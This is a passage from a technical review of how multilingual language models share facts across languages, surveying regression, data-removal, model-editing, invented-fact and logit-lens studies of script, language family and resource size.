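| Source of variation | Standard deviation (log-odds) | Change from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | 1.31 | +29 points |
| Problem | 1.21 | +27 points |
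| Model within its family | 0.73 | +17 points |
| Particular model in a particular language | 0.58 | +14 points |
| Language | 0.25 | +6 points |
| Reasoning variant | 0.13 | +3 points |

Enevoldsen and colleagues compared this with a version that left out language properties. Adding the properties explained 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how individual models did in particular languages. Resource size and grammatical distance can therefore predict that Marathi will be harder than German for most models, but they are much less useful for predicting which models will do especially badly in Marathi. For example, the open model Apertus-70B solved only 23% of the problems in English, although its size and the properties of English implied 75%.

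The 92% is not mainly a result of overfitting to the 15 languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues left out each language in turn and predicted its average from the other 14. The predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual averages and a typical error of 3.2 percentage points. The typical error was 6.0 points for a single model in the left-out language, but testing that model on 10 problems in the language reduced it to 4.2 points.

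Factual recall would probably be harder to predict. Even in arithmetic, some problems were unusually hard in one language but not in others. Enevoldsen and colleagues added a random effect for each combination of problem and language, and its standard deviation was 0.92, much larger than that for languages as a whole. This variation should be larger for facts, because a model may have read about a Catalan chapel only in Catalan, whereas it can learn addition from text in any language.

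They also added script to the statistical model. Script had no detectable effect, and the estimate for grammatical distance hardly changed. This is consistent with the script effect that Bandarkar and colleagues found for facts, since a word problem contains all the names a language model needs.

### Holding out a family or a script

A regression can fit its data well by capturing patterns peculiar to the sample. A stricter test is to leave out every pair that involves a given language family or script, fit the regression to the rest and predict the missing pairs. If grammar seems to matter only because Slavic languages resemble each other in many ways, a regression fitted without the Slavic pairs should predict those pairs badly.

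In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) used structural features of languages to predict the transfer scores of Longpre and colleagues, which measure how much text in one language helps a model predict text in another. They covered 24 languages, or 552 ordered pairs, and described each language by 387 features, such as whether it has postpositions. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. When they left one language at a time out of the training data, predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.71.

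Across scripts, the average correlation was higher when they left out a whole script (0.78) than when they left out single languages (0.67), and families gave a similar result. Harmsen and colleagues conclude that neither script nor family explains their predictions. But six of the nine scripts and six of the nine families in their sample contain only one language, so leaving out the group is the same as leaving out the language. These are the results for the other groups:

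| Group left out | Whole group left out | One language left out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Latin script | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Cyrillic script | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Indo-European family | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Afro-Asiatic family | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Austronesian family | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Predictions became worse for the two larger script groups and hardly changed for Indo-European, the only large family. The evidence against confounding is therefore reasonable for family, but weaker for script than the averages suggest.

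It is unclear whether the random forest learned anything about language pairs. A regression using only the grammatical similarity between two languages achieved a correlation of 0.04, and adding script, relatedness and geography raised it to 0.16. The random forest did much better with features of each individual language, but these also allow it to distinguish good source languages from bad ones. Korean, Japanese, Welsh, Mandarin and Pashto have average scores between −0.75 and −1.22 as sources, while the other 19 languages lie between −0.23 and +0.02. Identifying these five would account for much of the random forest's success. When both languages in a pair were new to it, the correlation fell to 0.41. Including terms for the source and target languages would show how much similarity contributes beyond the effects of the individual languages.

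A control using only five properties of each language (script, family, branch, region and size of Wikipedia) reached 0.62, compared with 0.71 for the 387 structural features. Harmsen and colleagues tested this difference by repeatedly resampling the source languages. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.11 to +0.41, so 24 languages are too few to show that the structural features predict better.

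They also compared the properties of pairs directly, after averaging the scores for the two directions. They tested each property alone with a Mantel test, and then all four together in a regression that also obtains its p-values by shuffling languages:

| Distance | Correlation alone | p-value | Coefficient with the others fixed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
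| Grammar and other structure | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Relatedness | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Geography | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

Only script remains significant in the joint regression. The coefficient for structure is larger than the one for script and close to structure's correlation on its own, but the estimate is too uncertain to be significant. The result for script is also less secure than it looks, because significance tests that shuffle languages can produce p-values that are too small when properties cluster by language family.

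### Removing the influence of resource size and script

English has the highest average transfer score as a source language. Harmsen and colleagues asked whether this reflects its structure or its large amount of text, and divided each score into two parts:

$$\text{transfer score} = T + b$$

The term *b* is the part predicted from the sizes of the two Wikipedias, relatedness, geography and difference in script. *T* is the remainder, which the paper attributes to linguistic structure. When the 24 languages are ranked by *T*, English falls from first to eleventh, and Marathi and Filipino rank highest.

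This shows that the ranking is sensitive to the adjustment, but not that Marathi is a better source of knowledge than English. Marathi's unadjusted average is −0.11, and it rises to the top because its small Wikipedia and unusual script lead to a low predicted score. The adjustment also removes relatedness and geography before testing structure, so whatever they have in common is attributed to *b*. It accounts for 12% of the variation in the scores used to fit it and for none in languages left out of the fit. Longpre and colleagues extrapolated most of the scores. Harmsen and colleagues describe the method as a diagnostic and caution that it doesn't identify causes.

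### A design for factual consistency

Most of these methods come from studies of grammar, arithmetic, word meanings or text prediction. A sound study of factual consistency could combine them to test, for example, whether a shared script makes a model more likely to give the same answer in two languages.

The choice of languages matters most, because no regression can separate properties that always occur together. The sample should include related languages with different scripts, such as Hindi and Urdu, Arabic and Maltese, or Turkish and Cyrillic-script Kazakh. It also needs unrelated languages that share a script, including scripts other than Latin. For example, Arabic, Persian and Uyghur belong to different families but all use forms of the Arabic script. Russian, Kazakh and Mongolian also belong to different families, and all three can be written in Cyrillic.

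The models should have public training text, so that the researchers can count how often each fact appears in each language. They would then record whether model *m* gives matching answers to question *q* in languages *i* and *j*, and fit a mixed-effects model such as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{match})}{1 - P(\text{match})} = \alpha_m + \boldsymbol{\beta}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_{ij} + \boldsymbol{\gamma}^{\top}\mathbf{f}_{qij} + u_{mi} + u_{mj} + v_{mq} + w_{ij}$$

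- **x** contains the properties of the pair, including script, relatedness and geography.
- **f** contains the number of documents that state the fact in each of the two languages.
- *u* allows for a model that gives unusual answers in one language.
- *v* allows for questions that are easy for a model in every language.
- *w* covers anything else about the pair that affects all questions and models.

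The term *w* is easy to forget, but without it, 1,000 questions for the Hindi–Urdu pair would count as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about script, although the pair provides only one comparison. The statistical model should also allow the *u* terms of related languages to be correlated. Guillot and Rousset recommend mixed-effects models with this kind of dependence in place of the Mantel test.

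The regression can control for general ability in each language using scores from a reading test such as Belebele, but it should not control for whether the answers are correct, because correctness is a mediator for transfer.

The researchers would fit the regression without vocabulary overlap to estimate the full effect of script, and again with overlap to see how much of that effect remains. The second estimate is harder to interpret, because some unmeasured property could influence both overlap and consistency. For example, documents that frequently mix two languages would create shared tokens and could also help a model connect names across the languages.

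Researchers can check whether the result depends on one group of languages by repeating the analysis without each language family and each script in turn, and can calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole families. They should also run the complete analysis on simulated answers in which script has no effect but related languages still resemble each other. If more than about 5% of these simulations produce a significant effect of script (p < 0.05), the p-value from the real answers is too small.

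## Adding or removing a fact in one language

An experiment that changes what a model learns can show whether the model transferred a particular fact between languages or learned it separately in each, which even a careful regression on a finished model cannot show. For example, researchers can delete a fact from the Persian training text, retrain the model and ask about the fact in Persian. They can also add a fact in only one language and ask about it in another.

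### Removing facts from Persian text

Oji and colleagues continued training an existing 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text. They mixed in 8 billion tokens of English and code to preserve what the model had already learned.

The test has 500 facts, 25 for each of 20 relations such as capital, religion and place of death. Of these, 386 concern subjects known worldwide and 114 concern subjects from the Persian-speaking world. Each question has one correct answer and four wrong ones. The model scores each answer in five differently worded full sentences, and the answer with the highest average score counts as its choice.

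Each question comes with two sets of wrong answers. The random set uses answers to other questions about the same relation. The hard set uses answers similar to the correct one, such as other large Iranian cities for the birthplace of an Iranian, so that a model can't identify the correct answer from the person's name alone.

Oji and colleagues trained the model on five versions of the Persian text and compared it with the original English model:

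| Persian training text | Text removed | Accuracy in Persian, hard set | Accuracy in Persian, random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Complete | none | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without random sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and object | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| With neutral sentences in place of those naming the subject | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.2% |

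The random removal, a control, deleted nearly as much text as the removal of all subjects but kept every sentence that mentioned the subject or object of a test fact. Accuracy stayed at about 47%, so the drop to 32.4% came from losing the relevant sentences, not from having less text.

On the hard set, direct reading in Persian accounts for about 14 percentage points of the accuracy with complete text. Transfer could account for another 6.4 points above the English model's 26.0%, or 32 of 500 facts, with a rough 95% interval of 1 to 12 points. The same calculation on the random set gives 11 points, so easy wrong answers would make transfer look almost twice as large.

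Deleting only the sentences that name both the subject and the object can leave a fact in the text, because a text can name Einstein in one sentence and continue with "He died in Princeton" in the next. After this deletion, the model still got 30.1% of facts right in Persian that it got wrong in English. When Oji and colleagues removed every sentence naming the subject, that figure fell to 24.4%. The model could hardly have transferred these facts from English, where it got them wrong, so the difference probably came from Persian text that the first deletion had missed.

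The full removal, however, is a stricter test than most real cases. It deletes the subject's name along with the fact, so the model has to connect the English spelling with a Persian one that never appeared in its training data. In most real cases, the training data usually includes some Persian text about the person, even if it lacks the fact in question.

The neutral sentences restored the name but not the fact, yet accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. Oji and colleagues suggest that the repetitive sentences taught the model a shallow Persian version of each name. But when they phrased the test as questions, the model trained with neutral sentences scored 2.9 points higher than the one trained without the names, so it is unclear whether seeing the name helps.

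### Facts the model knows in English

If the remaining correct answers in Persian come from transfer, they should mostly be to questions the model also answers correctly in English. After the full removal, the model answered 258 of the 500 hard questions correctly in English. It answered 39.9% of those correctly in Persian, compared with 24.4% of the other 242. If it guesses correctly 24.4% of the time when transfer fails, about a fifth of the 258 facts transferred.

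Some facts may be easier in both languages. Oji and colleagues argue against this because the English model shows almost no such gap (27.5% and 24.1%). That comparison is weaker than it looks, since a model without Persian training can't use clues in a Persian question. A model that reads both languages might pick the best-known city in each and be right or wrong in both for the same reason. A better control would be a model trained only on Persian text with the subjects removed. Oji and colleagues trained a Persian-only model, but on the complete text.

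Transfer was more common for subjects mentioned often in the English text. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, the transfer score was close to the floor. For those with 100,000 to 10 million, it was 46–51%. Even for subjects with 1 million to 10 million mentions, it was far below the 82% the model reached with complete Persian text.

Persian-related subjects appear far less often in the English text than general subjects, with a median count of 284 against 196,000, although both groups are about equally common in Persian. Their transfer score was also lower, at 25.0% against 41.5%. The main problem was that the model had little to transfer. It knew only 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts in English, so the 25.0% represents six facts. On the random set, the Persian-related facts scored higher than the general ones, 55.2% against 48.7%, because a Persian name rules out so many of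 the wrong answers.

Oji and colleagues measured English frequency but did not vary it, so frequent subjects may also differ from rare ones in other ways. Countries and major cities are common in text, and questions about capitals and continents were among the easiest. The model still answered about half of these questions correctly in Persian after the full removal. The experiment shows that the Persian sentences caused most of the correct answers, but the evidence that English frequency causes transfer is still only correlational.

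### Why one language pair is not enough

The difference in script may have limited transfer, but English and Persian also differ in vocabulary and word order, and people write about different subjects in them. A low score for a single pair could result from any of these differences.

Training the model again on the same Persian text written in Latin letters, with the same subjects removed, would be more informative than repeating the experiment with a Latin-script language such as Indonesian, which differs from Persian in much more than script. Oji and colleagues propose adding romanized text. Simple conversion might not help much, because the Persian spelling of "Einstein" becomes something like "aynshtyn", which probably shares few tokens with the English name. A third version could use the usual English spelling of every name. If only that version improved transfer, matching names would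 matter more than matching alphabets.

### Editing a fact into the weights

Removal experiments take a lot of compute because each version of the text requires a new training run. Model editing takes much less. It changes a few of a trained model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question, and researchers can then ask the same question in other languages.

Qi and colleagues used an editing method called ROME to change six facts that BLOOM-3b already had, such as that Steve Jobs worked for Apple. They replaced each answer with a false one in English. False answers are useful because the model is unlikely to have read them in any language. They then compared the model's scores for the true and false answers in five languages. For the three facts in their main results, the table gives the false answer's share of the combined score after the edit. Before the edit, this share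 was between 0.01 and 0.07 in every language.

| New "fact" | English | Spanish | Vietnamese | Hungarian | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Adobe created IBM Connections | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Sandy Bridge was a Samsung product | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| *RankC with English* | | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

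In Spanish and Vietnamese, the model now ranked the false answer above the true one, while in Hungarian and Greek it still ranked the true one higher. The other three facts showed the same pattern. Qi and colleagues chose facts whose names have the same tokens in all five languages, so shared names cannot explain the difference. Script and language family cannot explain it either, because Hungarian uses the Latin alphabet and Vietnamese is unrelated to English.

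Qi and colleagues conclude that consistency with English predicts where an edit will spread. But they tested only four target languages, and any property that separates Spanish and Vietnamese from Hungarian and Greek fits the results equally well. Training text is one such property, because BLOOM officially supports Spanish and Vietnamese but not Hungarian or Greek. Results from six facts in one model suggest the hypothesis but cannot distinguish it from this alternative.

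### Equal answers and shared storage

Ifergan and colleagues used editing on a larger scale to find out whether a model that answers correctly in two languages stores one copy of the fact or two. If it stores one, changing the fact through one language should also change the answer in the other, but if it stores two, the other answer should stay the same.

They tested four main models with about seven billion parameters each: BLOOM, which is multilingual, Qwen, which is mainly Chinese and English, and Llama 2 and Mistral, which are mainly English. For each of 13 languages, they edited 500 facts that the model had answered correctly, replacing the answer with another of the same type, such as a different city. Their sharing score is the percentage of successful edits for which the model also gives the new answer in the other language. These are the scores for edits made in English:

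| Language of the question | BLOOM | Qwen | Mistral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82 | 72 | 57 | 59 |
| French | 42 | 44 | 40 | 54 |
| Italian | 24 | 48 | 38 | 56 |
| Spanish | 28 | 48 | 41 | 56 |
| Russian | 4 | 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Bulgarian | 3 | 1 | 18 | 5 |
| Hindi | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Chinese | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Arabic | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The English row is below 100 because the scores are averages over several wordings, and an edit does not always carry over to a new wording. This makes the row a useful baseline for the other languages. In Llama 2, edits carried over to Italian and Spanish almost as reliably as to other English wordings, but hardly ever to languages in another script.

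A model's answers in two languages could often agree even when it shared little knowledge between them. BLOOM answered correctly in English for 62% of the facts it got right in Arabic. Editing facts in Arabic worked for 72% of Arabic wordings but changed only 1% of the English answers. By this test, BLOOM stores most of those facts separately for each language.

Sharing also depended on which language was edited. In Mistral, 36% of edits made in Ukrainian changed the English answer, but only 14% of edits made in English changed the Ukrainian one. Ifergan and colleagues suggest that the model has more robust versions of facts in Latin-script languages because those languages dominate its training text.

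They describe script as a dominant factor. Most of their comparisons cannot separate script from descent, because the Latin-script languages are all Germanic or Romance and the Cyrillic ones are all Slavic. Arabic and Hebrew are more informative, since they are related but have different scripts. No more than 6% of edits passed between them in either direction in any of the four models, which favours script as the explanation. However, editing worked poorly in Hebrew itself, which limits this evidence. In BLOOM, only 36% of successful Hebrew edits carried over to other Hebrew wordings.

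Hindi and Bengali partly contradict the pattern. Ifergan and colleagues list both as Devanagari languages, but Bengali has its own script. In BLOOM, 23% of Hindi edits changed the Bengali answer, but only 5% of Bengali edits changed the Hindi answer.

Training on more text in a second language only slightly increased how often edits carried over between languages. In a version of Mistral with extra training in Hebrew and English and added Hebrew tokens, 6% of English edits carried over to Hebrew, up from 1%, and 10% of Hebrew edits carried over to English, up from 2%.

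### What an edit measures

These results reveal how a model stores facts only if an edit behaves like something the model has learned. ROME treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. The layer receives a vector *k*, the key, which represents a subject such as Steve Jobs, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights to retrieve information about him. ROME changes the matrix so that the English key *k*₁ retrieves the new answer. If *r*₁ is the required change in the layer's output, the same subject's key in another language, *k*₂, receives the change

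$$\alpha\, r_1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_2}{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_1}$$

The matrix *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and including it keeps the edit from disturbing other facts. α is 1 when the two keys are identical, so the second language receives the whole change, and 0 when the keys have nothing in common by this measure.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, calculated α for edits made in English. In Llama 3.1 8B, it peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu in every layer. Even an α of 1 would not guarantee that an edit works in another language, because that language may need a different change in the output to produce the new answer. They found that much of the change these languages needed was in directions the English edit did not cover. When they trained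 the model to give translated sentences more similar keys, α rose substantially, but the edits worked better in other languages only in some cases.

An edit can therefore fail to spread even if the model stores the fact only once. If English and Hindi have different keys in the edited layer but draw on the same stored fact in a later layer, an English edit would change only the English answer, and the model would seem to store the fact twice. Conversely, if Spanish and English have nearly the same key, an English edit will also change the Spanish answer, making the fact look shared even if the model originally learned it separately in each language. Verma and colleagues caution that the layer these methods edit is not necessarily where a fact is stored.

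Ifergan and colleagues partly answer this objection. They also used ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on a single sentence and can change all the weights in the middle layers. Scores from the different methods had a correlation of 0.87, which makes it less likely that the script pattern comes from ROME's formula. But all the methods work from one prompt in one language, so they may share a weakness.

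Success rates also depend on how success is defined. Ifergan and colleagues require the model to write the new answer, while Verma and colleagues require only that the new answer become more probable than the old one. By the looser standard, ROME edits made in English succeeded 76% of the time in English, 83% in German, 63% in Hindi and 51% in Chinese on one set of facts. An edit is unlikely to spread to German better than it works in English. A likelier explanation is that the model only slightly preferred the old answer in some languages, so a small change, or none, was enough to put the new one ahead. That would also explain how Hindi can reach 63% with an α below 0.08.

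### Teaching invented facts

Invented facts avoid some of these problems because the model has no old answer to overwrite. In *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models across different languages*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 100 questions and answers about an imaginary future. In one, people in 2048 track their health with "genetic analytics". They translated the set into 16 other languages, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B on one language at a time, and tested each fine-tuned model on reworded questions in all 17 languages.

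After training in English, GPT-4o mini answered 97% of the questions correctly in English but only 19% in Zulu. Facts transferred relatively easily between Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, and more easily into languages with a lot of web text than into those with little. Zulu uses the Latin alphabet, so a shared script is not enough for facts to transfer well. The result fits the finding by Bandarkar and colleagues that a model's reading ability in the target language strongly affects how many facts it recalls.

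The models' weak Zulu is probably only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt instead of training the models on them, and accuracy was generally higher. With the fact in the prompt, a model still has to understand the question and write the answer, but it doesn't have to recall the fact from its weights. Some of the loss therefore seems to occur during recall, although fine-tuning may also have damaged the models' general abilities. Google Translate, which produced all the translations, may have made more errors in Zulu than in Spanish.

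Gaber and colleagues added invented facts during pretraining, which is closer to how models learn most facts, and found that very little transferred between English and Arabic or Russian. Fine-tuning experiments found far more transfer, including those in which Guo and colleagues taught models about new films and sports matches. Size and training history probably explain much of the difference. GPT-4o mini had learned to connect many languages before it saw the new facts, while Gaber and colleagues' models had to learn the languages and the facts together. The content may matter too. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid uncommon names, so a model can produce the Spanish answer by translating ordinary words from the English one. Gaber and colleagues' questions depend on recognising invented names.

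Edited and fine-tuned facts both spread most easily among the Romance languages and English. But an edited fact also has to compete with the old answer, which may survive in the other language. Wang and colleagues tested such competition by teaching GPT-4o mini one answer in English and a conflicting one in Turkmen. On average, 70.2% of its answers agreed with the English version, as did 90% of its answers in Danish. The model also learns new facts less accurately in languages with little text, so it may have learned the Turkmen answers less well to begin with.

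A direct comparison would teach the same invented facts to copies of one model by editing, by fine-tuning and by adding them to the pretraining text, always in the same source language. If the facts reached other languages in the same order with all three methods, researchers could use editing as a substitute for retraining that takes less compute. English and Arabic would be a useful pair to include. If pretrained facts passed between them much more often than edited ones, the low sharing scores of Ifergan and colleagues would reflect the editing method more than how models store facts.

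## How a model comes to store a fact once or twice

Editing experiments suggest that models often store a fact separately for languages in different scripts, but these experiments don't show how the copies arise. To find out, Blum and colleagues tracked the internal states of their two-million-parameter models, which learned invented facts in two artificial languages.

### Two invented languages

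The models learned four types of facts: a person's birth city, birth year, death city and death year. Each language was a set of sentence templates, usually five for each type of fact. A template was a string of random words with slots for a name and a city or year, which had the same tokens in both languages.

Blum and colleagues varied the share of facts stated in both languages from 0 to 30%, and stated each of the others in only one. For every fact stated in only one language, they left at least one template out of the training text. They tested recall in the same language by asking with the omitted templates, and tested transfer by asking with the other language's templates.

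The models answered more than 99% of questions correctly in the language where they had learned the fact, but between 40% and 100% in the other. Transfer improved when more facts appeared in both languages and when each language had more templates. Ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not help, and model size made little difference.

A model could also transfer one type of fact but not another. One model gave all the years correctly in the other language but not all the cities. Birth and death years came from separate lists, while birthplaces and places of death came from the same list of 100 cities, so the model may have confused the two kinds of place.

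### The unification score

Suppose a model has learned that Alice was born in Bern. Just before it names the city, its internal state is a long vector of numbers. If the model treats both languages alike, sentences about Alice's birthplace should produce similar vectors in both. The language unification score measures this:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{sim}(X, Y)}{\text{sim}(X, X)}\right]$$

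*X* and *Y* are the vectors for the same fact in the first and second language, sim is their average cosine similarity, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over facts. If two wordings in the same language have a similarity of 0.8 and two wordings in different languages have a similarity of 0.4, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means the language makes no difference to the similarity. An untrained model also scores about 1, because it does not yet distinguish anything, so the score is informative only once the model has learned the facts.

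Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. A second version, which compares how each sentence would change the model's weights, correlated at 0.94. Choosing the best runs by score worked about as well as choosing them with a small set of cross-language test questions.

Models that later transferred badly went through an early phase in which their internal states depended more on a sentence's language than on the fact it stated. Blum and colleagues conclude that early training largely determines whether a model represents a fact once or twice.

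The correlations alone do not show that separate representations cause poor transfer. The share of facts stated in both languages also correlated strongly with transfer, and it could raise both the score and the accuracy. Comparing only runs with the same share would remove this confounder.

Similar representations may also not be enough for a model to store a fact once. When von Rad and colleagues improved the tokenizer of their English–German model, at least 90% of sentences best matched their own translations by layer 10 of 16, instead of layer 13. Yet across all their language pairs, the tokenizer changed the benefit of one language for predicting text in the other by less than half a percentage point on average. That benefit concerns general text prediction, and their measure of shared factual storage did rise for some pairs, so the result limits the claim that similar representations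 lead to sharing but doesn't refute it for facts.

### Why a model might separate two languages

Blum and colleagues propose that models separate languages when language identity helps predict the answer and is easy to detect. Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so early in training, before a model has learned where particular people were born, it makes fewer errors if it guesses a Spanish city in a Spanish sentence. Language identity is easy to detect if most words occur in only one language. Networks tend to learn strong, simple patterns first, so an obvious and predictive language signal can shape the internal states before the model learns individual facts.

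To test the effect of informativeness, the researchers took a dataset in which few facts appeared in both languages and some cities and years happened to be more common in one language than in the other. They added the same number of new facts in one of two ways. The balanced version evened out how often each city and year appeared in the two languages, and the imbalanced version widened the differences. Transfer was consistently worst in the imbalanced version. Balancing helped even when no fact appeared in both languages.

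Their test with capital letters varied how easily the model could detect the language. When they put one language's templates in capitals, transfer fell. A model that reads text letter by letter normally needs several letters to recognise the language, but capitals let it do so almost at once.

This account would explain why Greek agrees less with other European languages than Indonesian does with English. A single Greek letter identifies the language, while a model needs more context to tell Indonesian from English. The account also gives geography a second possible role, because when speakers of different languages write about the same places, their training texts share more facts and the language of a question is a weaker clue to its answer.

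The account explains the effect of vocabulary size less well. In a larger vocabulary, more tokens are whole words that occur in only one language, which should make languages easier to detect and reduce agreement between them. But Ai and colleagues found slightly higher consistency in the model with the larger vocabulary.

### Language identity or shared tokens

A simpler explanation is that shared tokens carry facts across, because training on one language changes vectors that the other also uses.

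This cannot be the whole explanation, because transfer differed between the balanced and imbalanced datasets even though the languages shared the same tokens in both. The test with capitals is harder to interpret, since capitals also reduce the number of shared letters. But the templates were random words, so the letters they shared had no common meaning. If shared tokens helped only when they meant the same thing, these letters should not have helped.

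That conflicts with Gaber and colleagues' finding that meaningless overlap does little. In one of their tests, two copies of English shared a list of tokens, but each token stood for different text in each copy. Reading a fact in the other copy was worth −2.6% of reading it in the same copy, the same as with entirely separate tokens.

Differences in how names were tokenized may explain the conflict. In the experiments by Blum and colleagues, a person's name had the same tokens in both languages, so the models could easily connect two sentences about the same person. In the experiments with scrambled copies of English, the name had different tokens in each language. Making languages harder to tell apart may help only if the model can already match names across them.

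Researchers could test the two explanations by adding a marker to the start of each training sentence that identifies its language, while keeping every shared token. If facts transfer through shared tokens, the marker should make no difference. If a model stores facts separately because it can easily tell the languages apart, transfer should fall, especially for answers that are more common in one language, such as Spanish cities.

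Gaber and colleagues came close to running this test. They used two copies of English and gave matching tokens partly shared and partly separate vectors, so every token still showed which copy it came from. Reading a fact in the other copy was worth 8.6% when a fifth of each vector was shared, and 82.7% when half was shared. Facts can therefore transfer well even when every token identifies the language. For Arabic written with English words, keeping 1% of each vector separate lowered the value from 12.6% to 10.5%, which could be noise or a small effect of the language being detectable.

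However, language identity carried little information about subject matter in these experiments, because both copies of English came from the same collection of web text and the Arabic text was machine-translated from documents in it. The account based on language identity predicts the most harm when language is both easy to detect and informative about subject matter, so a decisive test would need both a marker and an imbalance in subject matter.

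An even balance of subjects is not enough for transfer. When Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English with identical text but separate tokens, the value of reading a fact in the other copy was −0.1%. The language-identity account could explain this result if language counts as informative whenever tokens are separate, since it determines which version of a word comes next. With this broader definition, however, the account would fit almost any failure between languages with different words, which would make it hard to disprove.

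### A shared solution that training misses

A model can store a fact once even when two languages have no tokens in common. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models with up to about one billion parameters on two to eight copies of English, each with its own tokens. A model with 42 million parameters took five times as many training steps to reach a given loss with eight copies as with one. This slowdown disappeared when matching tokens started with identical vectors, although training could then change each vector separately.

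Gaber and colleagues found that the same head start also helps with facts, raising the value of reading a fact in the other copy to 78.6%, or 84.6% if the two copies had identical text. Without it, the models arranged the tokens of each copy in a similar way but did not place matching tokens together, and almost no facts transferred between the copies. The large effect of the starting point fits the idea that early training matters.

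Translations helped less than one might expect. Howe and Wingate presented some texts twice in a row, in two different copies of English. The models soon learned to predict the second version from the first almost perfectly, but with only two copies of English, this did not make them better at predicting ordinary text. Translations did help when there were eight copies, though in the largest model only when they made up half of the training data. Most of these results come from single runs and measure text prediction, not factual recall. But they show that a model can learn to translate without using that ability to share what it learns between languages, which may be why some language pairs have good name translation but poor consistency.

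The same problem can occur within one language. Howe and Wingate taught models with 35 million parameters facts about 15,000 invented people, written as biographies, as questions and answers, or as both. These are the results for completing a fact in a biography:

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, with separate tokens for each | 51.5% |
| Both formats, with the same tokens | 18.8% |

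In both cases, the models learned the question-and-answer format almost perfectly but learned the biographies less well as a result. Sharing tokens made this trade-off worse, which shows that it does not guarantee shared storage. The result may not hold for models with spare capacity, because the researchers chose enough people to strain a model of this size.

### Following an answer through the layers

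For larger models, researchers usually study the finished model with the logit lens. They apply the model's final output step to the internal state after a middle layer to see which token the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

*Lost in Multilinguality* applies this method to Llama 2 7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven. The researchers tracked how highly each layer ranked the correct answer in the question's language and in English. In Llama 2, both versions began to rise in rank at layer 12. At layer 28 of 32, the English version started to fall while the version in the question's language kept rising. The same shift occurred in BLOOM at layer 19 of 24.

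The internal states for a question and its translation were most similar in the middle layers, where their cosine similarity peaked at about 0.8. To find out what these states had in common, the researchers compared questions about different relations, such as a capital and an official language, and questions about the same relation with different answers, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain. In both Llama 2 and BLOOM, the states for different relations separated at about layer 9. The states for different answers separated later, at layer 12 in Llama 2 and layer 15 in BLOOM. The models seem to identify the relation first, then the answer, and finally the words for it in the question's language.

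When a model was right in English but wrong in another language, the correct answer still rose in the middle layers, but a wrong one overtook it at the switch near the end. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 favoured the English word "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered with the Chinese word for "Toronto".

The researchers call the switch the main point of failure. To test this, they replaced the last few layers with a linear step, fitted for each language on questions the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. That removes only about 16% of Llama 2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's. A better replacement might fix more, but many of the errors could still arise before the switch.

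Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found that earlier failures were more common in Llama 3.2 3B. They tested 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model completed 21.3% of the prompts correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared around layer 21, but the final answer was wrong. In the other 78.3%, the model did not retrieve the correct answer even in English.

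The two studies conflict less than they appear to from these figures. *Lost in Multilinguality* concentrates on facts the model gets right in English, which excludes facts it never learned. Lu and colleagues count every error, so the 78.3% can include facts the model would also get wrong in English.

Some of those facts were in the weights anyway. Adding five solved examples to the prompt made the correct English answer appear in the middle layers much more often. The examples do not contain the fact, so they must have helped the model retrieve it, perhaps by showing what kind of answer the prompt required.

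Lu and colleagues also changed the model's internal states directly, by adding at layer 21 the average difference between its states when it translated a word and when it answered a factual question. The share of correct intermediate English answers that led to a correct final answer rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. Accuracy improved more in Chinese, Japanese and Korean than in French and Spanish, where the model already converted more answers correctly.

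This suggests that script affects the final wording. Conversion is also easier in French and Spanish because many answers, such as "Paris", are spelled the same as in English. With only five languages, the study cannot separate the effect of script from the effect of language family.

### Larger models rely less on English

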